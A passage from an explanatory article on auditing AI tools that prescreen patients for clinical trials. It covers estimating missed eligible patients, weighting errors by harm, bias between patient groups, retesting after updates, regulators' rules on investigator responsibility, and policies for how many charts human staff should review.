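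Negative predictive value, the share of rejections that are correct, is misleading in the same way. At its planned pass mark, TRIAGE had a negative predictive value of 94.8% but a sensitivity of 78.3%, so it missed more than one in five eligible patient-trial pairs. Sensitivity and positive predictive value, with the counts behind them, are much more informative when eligibility is rare.

### Checking the patients whom the software rejected

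Sensitivity is also the hardest figure to measure in routine use because of the verification bias that affected the RECTIFIER trial. Suppose software screens 1,000 patients and passes 120, and staff confirm that 80 of those qualify.

Now suppose staff also read a random 100 of the 880 rejected charts and find two patients who qualify. The estimate for the whole rejected group is:

880 × 2/100 = 17.6 missed patients

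sensitivity = 80 / (80 + 17.6) ≈ 82%

Two patients are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 100 is about 0.5% to 7%, which corresponds to roughly 5 to 62 missed patients and a sensitivity of 56% to 94%. Reading 400 charts and finding eight would give the same estimate with a narrower sensitivity range, about 70% to 90%. That is a lot of reading, but hospitals can spread it over months.

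Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes the review more efficient. The San Antonio software missed two patients, both with scores just under the pass mark. If 100 of the 880 rejected patients scored just under the mark, staff could read all 100 of their records and a random 100 from the other 780. Suppose they find 12 eligible patients in the first group and one in the second. Scaling the second result up to 780 patients gives 7.8, so the estimate is 12 + 7.8, or about 20 missed patients. Pooling the two samples as 13 out of 200 would give 57, nearly three times as many.

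A related bias affects the best-known public tests. In the TREC Clinical Trials tracks, a competition for software that finds trials for a patient, assessors judged only trials that the competing systems had ranked near the top. The 2021 collection held about 375,000 trials, and when Jin and colleagues tested TrialGPT on it, they searched only the 26,149 that assessors had judged for at least one patient. TrialGPT's search step found over 90% of the relevant trials in its tests, but that figure leaves out any suitable trial that every earlier system had overlooked.

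### Weighting errors by harm

The software in San Antonio made five errors, and accuracy treats them all alike.

| Error | Number | Direction | Possible harm if nobody catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score just under the pass mark | 2 | False exclusion | The patient never hears about the trial |
| Lewy body disease taken for Alzheimer's disease | 2 | False inclusion | The patient receives a drug for the wrong disease, and the trial's results are less clear |
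| Recent cardiac exacerbation overlooked | 1 | False inclusion | The drug injures a patient whom the protocol was meant to protect |

The cardiac error is potentially the worst, but somebody would probably catch it before the first dose. A sensible weight has to allow for that:

expected harm per error = chance that nobody catches it × harm if nobody does

Suppose missing a safety exclusion has a harm of 100 and losing an eligible patient has a harm of 10. If later checks catch 95% of missed safety exclusions, each one has an expected harm of 5. Nobody opens the rejected charts, so the harm of losing an eligible patient stays at 10. At prescreening, then, losing an eligible patient could reasonably count for more than missing a safety exclusion. But if staff come to trust the software and catch only 80% of missed safety exclusions, the expected harm of each rises to 20, and missing one should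 count for more. The right weights depend on how carefully people check afterwards, so a hospital that cuts back its chart review should recalculate them.

Human review may also be least reliable on the cases that software gets wrong. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, the basic score counted an error about the side of the body the same as one about lymph nodes, so two observers independently rated the severity of the model's eight failures. The average ratings were high, and in four of the eight cases at least one human reviewer had also made an error. If the same confusing notes cause errors by both software and people, human review will catch fewer of the software's errors than its overall accuracy suggests.

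Harm weights also help with choosing a pass mark. When Patel and colleagues lowered TRIAGE's pass mark from 0.40 to 0.13, sensitivity rose from 78.3% to 98.7%, and specificity fell only from 98.5% to 97.6%. The published rates imply that about 159 of the 820 pairs tested were eligible, so the lower mark would miss about 32 fewer eligible pairs and wrongly pass about six more ineligible ones. It is the better choice unless a false inclusion is more than five times as bad as a missed patient, which seems unlikely at prescreening. The improvement may be smaller for new patients because the researchers appear to have picked the lower mark using the test results.

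The weights given to different errors are value judgements, so the people running the audit should agree on them before anyone sees the results. Even then, a weighted total can hide a dangerous error among many trivial ones, so the audit should report missed safety exclusions separately. A test needs to include many safety exclusions to show that the software rarely misses them. If the software catches all 30 in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%.

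### Differences between groups of patients

An overall sensitivity of 84% could hide a difference between 88% in a large group and 70% in a smaller one. Ghosh and colleagues found few subgroup analyses of this kind in trial matching, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 is still limited.

The preprint *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* reports the largest experiment. The researchers wrote 15 patient descriptions for each of 58 trial protocols and produced every description in 34 versions, a neutral one with no personal identity and 33 that differed only in details such as race, gender, income or housing. Nine models rated them, giving 5.3 million evaluations. On a five-point eligibility scale, most scores were within 0.05 points of the neutral version's. Only homelessness changed the score by more than the 0.1 points the researchers had set as trivial, lowering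 it by 0.12.

Homelessness lowered the models' scores much more when they rated whether a patient would follow the trial's schedule. That score fell by 0.60 points, and the score for the patient's resources fell by 0.72. Many protocols let investigators exclude anyone who is unlikely to comply, so software that also predicts compliance could reject homeless patients whose medical eligibility it had assessed fairly. Some homeless patients do have difficulty attending visits. But a model given only the fact that someone is homeless is guessing about that person, whereas a coordinator can ask and perhaps arrange transport.

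This design isolates the effect of a label by holding the medical facts constant, so it cannot detect a difference that arises because the facts are harder to find for some groups. CancerNetwork mainly uses that explanation for the gap of about seven F1 points between white and Black patients in Massive Bio's study. Loaiza-Bonilla, Yost and Kurnaz (2026) describe the gaps between groups as modest, and none exceeded the study's preset limit of 10 points.

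F1 is a poor measure for this purpose because it changes with the share of patients who are eligible. If software had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.84 in every group, the overall values in that study, its F1 score would be 0.84 in a group where half of the pairs are eligible and 0.77 in one where 32% are, even though the error rates are the same. Two groups can also have similar F1 scores when one has more false exclusions and the other has more false inclusions. Separate sensitivities and specificities for each group would have been much more useful than a limit on F1.

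Classifying the errors by cause can help test CancerNetwork's explanation. If missing records explain the extra false exclusions among Black patients, most of those exclusions should fall under "missing from the record", and the remedy is to obtain the records. If they fall under "wrong inference", the model itself needs attention.

Some developers try to correct the model. Yin and colleagues describe FairPM, which slightly lowered accuracy but greatly reduced the differences between groups in the share of patients passed and in sensitivity. The difference in sensitivity is the better target for eligibility, because groups can differ in what share of their members qualify. *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (2024) tested another correction, EquityGuard, on how well models rank trials for a patient. For LLaMA3 8B, a small model that is now old, the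 ranking score for patients described as low-income rose from 81.3% to 89.8%. The uncorrected scores for five groups defined by race or sex were all between 68.6% and 69.2%, so there was little to correct between them.

A hospital with notes in two languages should also compare the errors in each. Wójcik and colleagues note that developers have tested the leading systems mostly on English-language records.

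Few hospitals will have enough patients to do any of this well. A study needs about 260 eligible patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 84% and 74%. San Antonio had 11 eligible patients in total. Hospitals that use the same software could pool their results, provided they follow the same adjudication rules. The sample of rejected charts also has to include enough charts from each group, because false exclusions are the errors that keep a group out of trials.

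### Testing again after an update

An audit covers only one version of the software. Morrison and colleagues warn that proprietary models such as GPT-4 can change their behaviour over time, and suggest that hospitals avoid this by running smaller models themselves. A local model stays the same until somebody replaces it, but its results can still change if the hospital adopts a new note template or the sponsor amends the protocol.

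A practical approach is to keep a set of adjudicated cases, run each new version of the screening tool on it, and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version gets 180 of 200 judgements right and the new one gets 184. The new version might have corrected 10 old errors and introduced six. An exact test on those 16 changes gives a p-value of about 0.45, so the improvement could easily be chance. The six new errors need close review whatever the p-value, because one of them may be a safety exclusion that the old version caught.

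The developers should not tune prompts on these cases, or the score will rise without the software improving at screening new patients. The set also needs regular additions, because cases from 2024 contain no drugs approved in 2026. Software could screen them all correctly and still fail to recognise a new antifungal as a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor.

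## Where human oversight belongs

Regulators hold the investigator responsible for who enters a trial, but they largely let hospitals decide how much of the earlier screening is checked by a person. Each hospital therefore has to choose where its staff will check the software's work, and they will catch some errors and miss others wherever they check.

### Who answers for eligibility

Under ICH E6(R3), in EMA's edition of July 2026, an investigator who delegates screening to a coordinator or a software company remains responsible for it and must supervise it in proportion to the risk to participants and the importance of the data. A qualified physician who is an investigator or sub-investigator is responsible for medical decisions in the trial.

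The American rule is much shorter. Section 312.60 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *General responsibilities of investigators*, makes the investigator responsible for following the investigational plan and protecting the subjects in their care. It does not mention eligibility, but an investigator who gives a trial drug to someone the protocol excludes has not followed the plan. Training slides from UMD CERSI, a centre for regulatory science at the University of Maryland, explain that the investigator need not be a doctor, because a physician on the team can do the work that requires medical expertise. The investigator must still supervise in practice. Tate, writing for the research ethics organisation PRIM&R, describes four FDA warning letters to investigators who failed to personally supervise their studies.

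Section 312.60 applies to drug trials. The Common Rule, the general US regulation on research with human subjects, does not directly address investigators' responsibilities, as the federal advisory committee SACHRP points out in *Attachment C*. In a trial of a care programme, such as the heart failure trial that used RECTIFIER, the answer may therefore depend more on the protocol and the hospital's own rules.

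An investigator who thinks an excluded patient would be safe in the trial cannot enrol them on that judgement alone. Under ICH E6(R3), investigators may depart from the protocol only to remove an immediate hazard to participants. Other changes, except administrative ones, need prior approval from the ethics committee. Sponsors still sometimes grant waivers. Under EORTC's *Protocol Deviations*, a guide from a European cancer research organisation, an investigator can request one when a patient fails an eligibility test. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, argues that the sponsor's waiver is not enough because the ethics committee must approve the enrolment beforehand, and the ICH text supports that view. A waiver for one patient also sets no precedent, so software should not learn from past enrolments that a fourth line of therapy is acceptable when the protocol allows three.

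### Why the rules barely reach prescreening

These duties mostly concern people who are in a trial. A patient whose chart the software reads has not consented to anything and is probably not yet a "subject" under section 312.60. The investigator chapter of ICH E6(R3) does not mention prescreening, but other provisions are relevant. Ethics committees review the recruitment process, and a site that sets up a computer system specifically for trials has to meet the guideline's requirements for such systems in proportion to the risks.

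Guidance on AI adds little. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) was still a draft in May 2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the draft covers only models that support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A tool that lists patients for a coordinator to call seems to fall outside that scope, unless its output becomes part of the evidence for a drug application. EMA's September 2024 reflection paper on AI covers a medicine's whole life cycle, including trials, but it is also advice, not law.

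| Text | Status and date | Does it cover prescreening? |
|---|---|---|
| ICH E6(R3), EMA edition | In effect since 23 July 2025, with a second annex to follow on 15 January 2027 | Only indirectly, through recruitment and computer systems |
| 21 CFR 312.60 | Binding US regulation since 1987, later amended | Not mentioned |
| FDA guidance on AI | Draft of 7 January 2025, without the force of law | Probably not |
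| *EMA Q&A on GCP*, on waivers | Advice, online by 2022 | No, it concerns departures from the approved criteria |

Wójcik and colleagues describe a governance gap in which tools that produce prescreening lists influence a regulated trial without appearing in its protocol. The gap matters more when software wrongly rejects a patient than when it wrongly passes one. If nobody catches a wrongly passed patient before the first dose, the investigator has a protocol deviation to document, but nobody approaches a wrongly rejected patient, so that error leaves nothing to document. A hospital that checks only what the rules require could easily keep a clean record while missing many eligible patients.

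### Approving the software's version of the protocol

Before the software screens anyone, somebody has to turn the protocol's eligibility criteria into queries, prompts or rules. A mistake in converting a criterion affects every patient it applies to, so catching mistakes here prevents many errors with the least effort.

The approver can check a rule without reading code by having staff run invented patients through the software. For a 28-day washout, these could be patients who took their last dose 27, 28 and 29 days ago, one whose letter gives only the month, and one with no date. If the software passes the patient at 27 days, the rule is wrong. The approver also needs to see how the software treats missing information. Under the tips in the Dallas radiotherapy study, for example, a patient whose record didn't mention earlier radiotherapy was counted as having had none. That may be reasonable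 for prescreening, but an investigator should know about it.

The investigator, or a coordinator given that task, can approve the rules for the site. If the protocol can be read in two ways, the sponsor has to choose between them. CenterWatch's *Ask the Experts* prints a question to FDA about a trial whose investigators had agreed at a meeting to use a treatment chart to help select patients. The questioner asked whether a site that ignored the chart and followed the protocol's criteria was deviating. A rule for counting lines of therapy in screening software resembles that chart, but most of the software's users will never see the rule. If either conflicts with the protocol, the protocol ought to prevail because the ethics committee approved it.

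The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* proposes that coordinators and oncologists validate the whole process, from the protocol text to the facts people extract from charts. It places this evaluation after deployment, by which time a wrong rule may have been rejecting patients for weeks.

Approval will not catch a misread letter or a missing record, because the rule is correct in those cases.

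### Referring what the software cannot settle

Referral catches cases where the software recognises that the record is incomplete or unclear. When TrialTriage, Kern's system, emails the investigator about a missing item, it sends a reminder after 24 hours without a reply and leaves the case for manual review after 48.

Kern tested this exchange on six unclear synthetic cases, playing the role of the investigator. Four replies supplied the missing data, and the system reclassified those patients as eligible. The other two replies contained nothing useful, so those cases stayed unclear. The exchange therefore works technically, but the test did not measure whether busy investigators would reply. Oncologists at Dana-Farber left most of another tool's emails unanswered. The delay may also matter, because TrialTriage waits up to 48 hours for an answer, and Kern cites evidence that 20% of patients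 had started another treatment when notifications took that long. A coordinator could probably find a missing blood test faster, leaving the investigator to answer questions of judgement.

The reply also has to be stored permanently. TrialTriage never writes to the patient's record, so a performance status sent by email stays out of the chart unless someone enters it. The version Kern tested kept its log for only seven days, although the vendor sells one with longer storage. An inspector who asked a year later why the system had classified a patient as eligible might find no answer.

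The best results on real patients for software that refers some cases to people come from Memorial Sloan Kettering. *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025) tested MSK-MATCH on past records of 731 patients and six breast cancer trials. The software settled 61.9% of cases by itself and referred 38.1% to people. The combined workflow had 98.6% accuracy, 98.4% sensitivity and 98.7% specificity, which matched or exceeded the results of people alone and the software alone.

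The accuracy of 98.6% therefore belongs to the software and the reviewers together. If the reviewers got every referred case right, all the errors were in the cases that the software settled, and its error rate there was:

1.4% / 61.9% ≈ 2.3%

The saving in time is hard to interpret. Reviewers who started from the software's explanations took 43 seconds per referred case instead of 20 minutes. With 38 of every 100 cases referred, review would take about 27 minutes, compared with 33 hours for reviewing all 100 by hand. But the 731 patients had 88,518 documents, about 121 each. In 43 seconds, a reviewer can check whether a quoted passage supports the software's answer, but can't look for a letter that the software missed. Staff at Emory and Penn showed signs of automation bias even though they spent far longer on each chart.

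The New York team planned a prospective study starting in January 2026. Clinicians would alternate monthly between this workflow and usual care, a research coordinator would check the referred cases, and the main outcome would be enrolment within 60 days of a patient's first visit.

If the software refers only low-confidence cases for human review, errors made with high confidence go unreviewed. GPT-5-mini often made such errors when counting lines of therapy. Hospitals can reduce the problem by also referring any record that mentions treatment elsewhere or lacks an exact date for the last dose, regardless of the model's confidence.

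A referral can also flag a patient who may become eligible later. *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (Leach, Klusty and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof of concept at the University of Kentucky that treats eligibility as a state that can change and suggests steps that could make a patient eligible. If a patient is four days short of completing a washout, "check again on 8 May" is much more useful to the trial team than "not eligible".

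### Opening rejected charts

Staff who regularly read a random sample of rejected charts can find false exclusions and estimate how many eligible patients the software misses. But if they read one rejected chart in ten, they will see only about one in ten of the patients the software wrongly rejected.

Staff can find more wrongly rejected patients by tracing each error to its cause. Suppose the sample includes a patient the software rejected because it mistook planned radiotherapy for past treatment. Staff can then list everyone it rejected on that criterion alone and read those charts, perhaps 30 out of 700. They need to do this every week or two, because a patient with advanced cancer may start another treatment before anyone reads the chart.

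A coordinator who has not seen the software's reasons may still make the same mistake as the software when working from the same incomplete record. Checking a sample of the patients the software excluded misses anyone whom a database query removed earlier, unless the hospital samples those patients too. It also doesn't detect patients whom the software wrongly included.

### Confirmation by the investigator

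False inclusions should come to light at eligibility confirmation, when the investigator has new test results and has spoken to the patient. Finding them this late is expensive. Kern cites a cost of $25,000 for each patient who fails formal screening, plus up to 8.5 hours of staff time. A coordinator could read about 25 charts in that time. The patient has also gone through tests and hoped to join the trial.

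Confirmation catches errors only if the investigator looks at the evidence. An investigator given a page of the software's green ticks and a signature box can easily sign it unread. Showing the dated source for each important criterion before the software's answer would be safer. TrialTriage ends by emailing the investigator for approval of all its classifications. That may be acceptable for a prescreening list, provided nobody later treats the approval as confirmation that each patient qualifies.

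The investigator never sees the patients the software rejected, so confirming eligibility cannot catch a false exclusion. It can also miss changes that happen after the investigator signs, such as a new prescription.

### After an update or an amendment

Testing a new software version on stored cases can catch errors it introduces. After a protocol change, staff also have to decide which patients to screen again. If an amendment shortens a washout period, some earlier rejections are no longer correct. If it adds a prohibited drug, staff need to recheck patients who have passed screening but not yet received their first dose of the study treatment.

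The date on which software adopts an amended rule also matters. Suppose the sponsor issues an amendment on 1 September that cuts a washout from 28 days to 21, and the ethics committee approves it on 20 September. Software that adopts the new rule on 1 September could clear a patient for a first dose of the trial drug on 10 September, 24 days after their last dose of the earlier drug, although the approved protocol still requires 28. A company that updates the software at all its hospitals at once could easily make this mistake, because the approval may take effect on different dates at different sites.

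Wójcik and colleagues ask how an inspector could reconstruct a decision that AI had influenced. At a minimum, the hospital would need a record of the software and protocol versions, the passages the model received, its answer, and the name of the person who accepted or changed it. The hospital can also use this record to identify which patients a faulty version affected.

A review after each change to the software or protocol misses problems that arise when neither has changed. For example, if doctors start recording steroid doses in a different part of the chart, the software may stop finding them. Checking samples regularly is a better way to notice such problems.

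### How much to review

Some would have people review every patient. They can argue that a wrongly rejected patient deserves as careful a look as anyone else, and that nobody can predict all of the software's mistakes. Others would review only the patients the software passes, because staff time is scarce and the investigator will check those patients again later. The RECTIFIER trial took this approach and found many more eligible patients than manual review did. A compromise is to focus review on cases where an error is likely or would do serious harm. MSK-MATCH does part of this by focusing review on uncertain cases.

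In an invented example, software screens 1,000 patients, of whom 70 are eligible. It passes 100 (40 eligible), marks 200 as unclear (20 eligible) and rejects 700 (10 eligible). Reviewing a chart takes 20 minutes, and reviewers recognise 90% of the eligible patients whose charts they open.

| Policy | Charts read | Staff time | Eligible patients found (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient | 1,000 | 333 hours | 63 |
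| Only those passed | 100 | 33 hours | 36 |
| Those passed or unclear, and one in ten of those rejected | 370 | 123 hours | About 55 |

Most of the improvement over reading only the passed charts comes from also reading the unclear ones. Reading a sample of the rejected charts takes another 23 hours and finds about one more patient, so it is mainly useful for measuring what the software misses.

Full review finds the most patients only if reviewers stay accurate through all 1,000 charts. If they recognised 75% of eligible patients instead of 90%, they would find about 53, slightly fewer than under the mixed policy, with nearly three times the work. The coordinator in San Antonio recognised far less than 75%.

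Full review protects against automation bias only when people judge the chart before they see the software's answer. After a few hundred correct rejections, most reviewers will probably start to skim. Reviewing only the passed charts carries a similar risk, because reviewers know the software has already judged those patients eligible. Reviewers have less of an answer to defer to when the software flags a case as unclear, although a persuasive explanation can still sway them. Under any of these policies, a hospital could hide the software's answer on a random tenth of the reviewed charts and compare the results with those from the rest.

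Estimates of staff time also need to include work outside the review. Kern cites a study of IBM's Watson in 102 people with lung cancer. The software took a median of 15.5 seconds per case, but staff had to perform 8,088 manual actions, about 79 per patient, to enter data or get a clinician's interpretation.

Hospitals can also keep their usual search running beside the software. In a six-month study at a precision oncology tumour board, Fang and colleagues found that TrialGPT 2.0 contributed trials that the routine workflow had missed. These trials made up 69% of the clinicians' final recommendations, and the number of cases with at least one recommendation rose by 90.9%. The clinicians were choosing trials to recommend rather than confirming eligibility, and a patient who receives a recommendation may not enrol. Keeping the usual search gives patients whom the software overlooks a second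 chance of being matched, but hospitals may be tempted to drop it because running both saves no staff time.

People can disagree about which errors matter most. MRCT Center's *Good Clinical Practice in Practice* (2026), a set of answers from a webinar on ICH E6(R3), records a participant's objection to emphasising some eligibility criteria over others, since each one helps to define the intended patients. This is a fair objection to relaxing a criterion at confirmation, where the patient has to meet them all, but a weaker one to checking some criteria more carefully at prescreening. ICH E6(R3) tells sponsors to evaluate risks by how likely the harm is, how easily someone would detect it, and how serious it would be. By those standards, a drug that could make the trial treatment toxic deserves more attention than an agreement to use contraception, which staff will ask every patient about anyway.

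For most trials, the mixed policy seems the best use of limited time. Full review makes sense for a rare disease trial, which may have only 60 candidates, because reading all their charts takes about 20 hours. It also makes sense for the first few weeks of any new tool, before the hospital knows how it fails. Reviewing only the passed charts is hard to justify unless a sample has shown that the software rejects very few eligible patients.

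### A line of therapy that depends on one date

Suppose the woman with colon cancer had her adjuvant chemotherapy at another hospital, and her record says only that it ended "in early 2025". Her cancer returned on 15 July 2025, and she has had two regimens since. The protocol allows two earlier lines and counts the adjuvant course as one if the cancer returned within six months of the last dose. She therefore meets the criterion only if her last dose was before 15 January, because otherwise the adjuvant course counts as a third line.

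The software should refer her to the coordinator and identify which date is missing. The coordinator then needs the other hospital's record of the last dose and the report that dates the relapse.

Now suppose the last dose was on 20 January, so the six months ended on 20 July. A scan showed the relapse on 15 July, but a biopsy confirmed it only on 30 July, and the protocol does not specify which date counts. The sponsor's physician has to decide this in writing, not the coordinator or the software, and the site should then apply that ruling to every patient. The investigator uses the ruling and both hospital documents to decide whether the patient meets the criterion. If the scan date counts, she has had three lines of treatment and is ineligible, and the investigator has no authority to enrol her anyway.

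If the software had filled in 1 January as the date treatment ended, it would have passed her on this criterion, and a reviewer under any of the policies could have noticed that the date was a guess. If it had filled in 1 March and rejected her, staff who read only the passed charts would not have seen the guess. Under the mixed policy, her chart would have had a one in ten chance of being sampled, unless the hospital automatically referred charts with missing dates.

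### A drug that the patient might be able to stop

The man with pancreatic cancer takes itraconazole, a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor, which his trial protocol forbids. The software can reject him correctly and with high confidence, so a policy of referring only uncertain cases for human review would miss him. The hospital also needs to refer patients whose only obstacle is a drug that a doctor might stop or replace.

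Several people then have a decision to make, and they need different evidence.

| Person | Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial pharmacist | Whether the protocol prohibits the drug, and how long the washout lasts | The ingredient, dose and route, the protocol's wording, and a current drug database |
| Doctor treating the infection | Whether he can safely stop or switch | The history of the infection, and which other drugs he has tried |
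| Patient | Whether to accept the change and join the trial | An explanation of the risks of both |
| Investigator | Whether he is eligible | The pharmacist's finding, the other doctor's written opinion, and the date of his last dose |

The coordinator collects these documents and asks the man what he actually takes. A software summary can help the coordinator find the right pages, but the investigator should see the documents themselves.

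If a patient takes itraconazole but his chart doesn't list it, both the software and a reviewer who reads every page will pass him. Only asking the patient, or perhaps checking with his pharmacy, would reveal the drug. Someone should ask him at eligibility confirmation and again on the day of the first dose, since another doctor could have prescribed an antifungal in the meantime.
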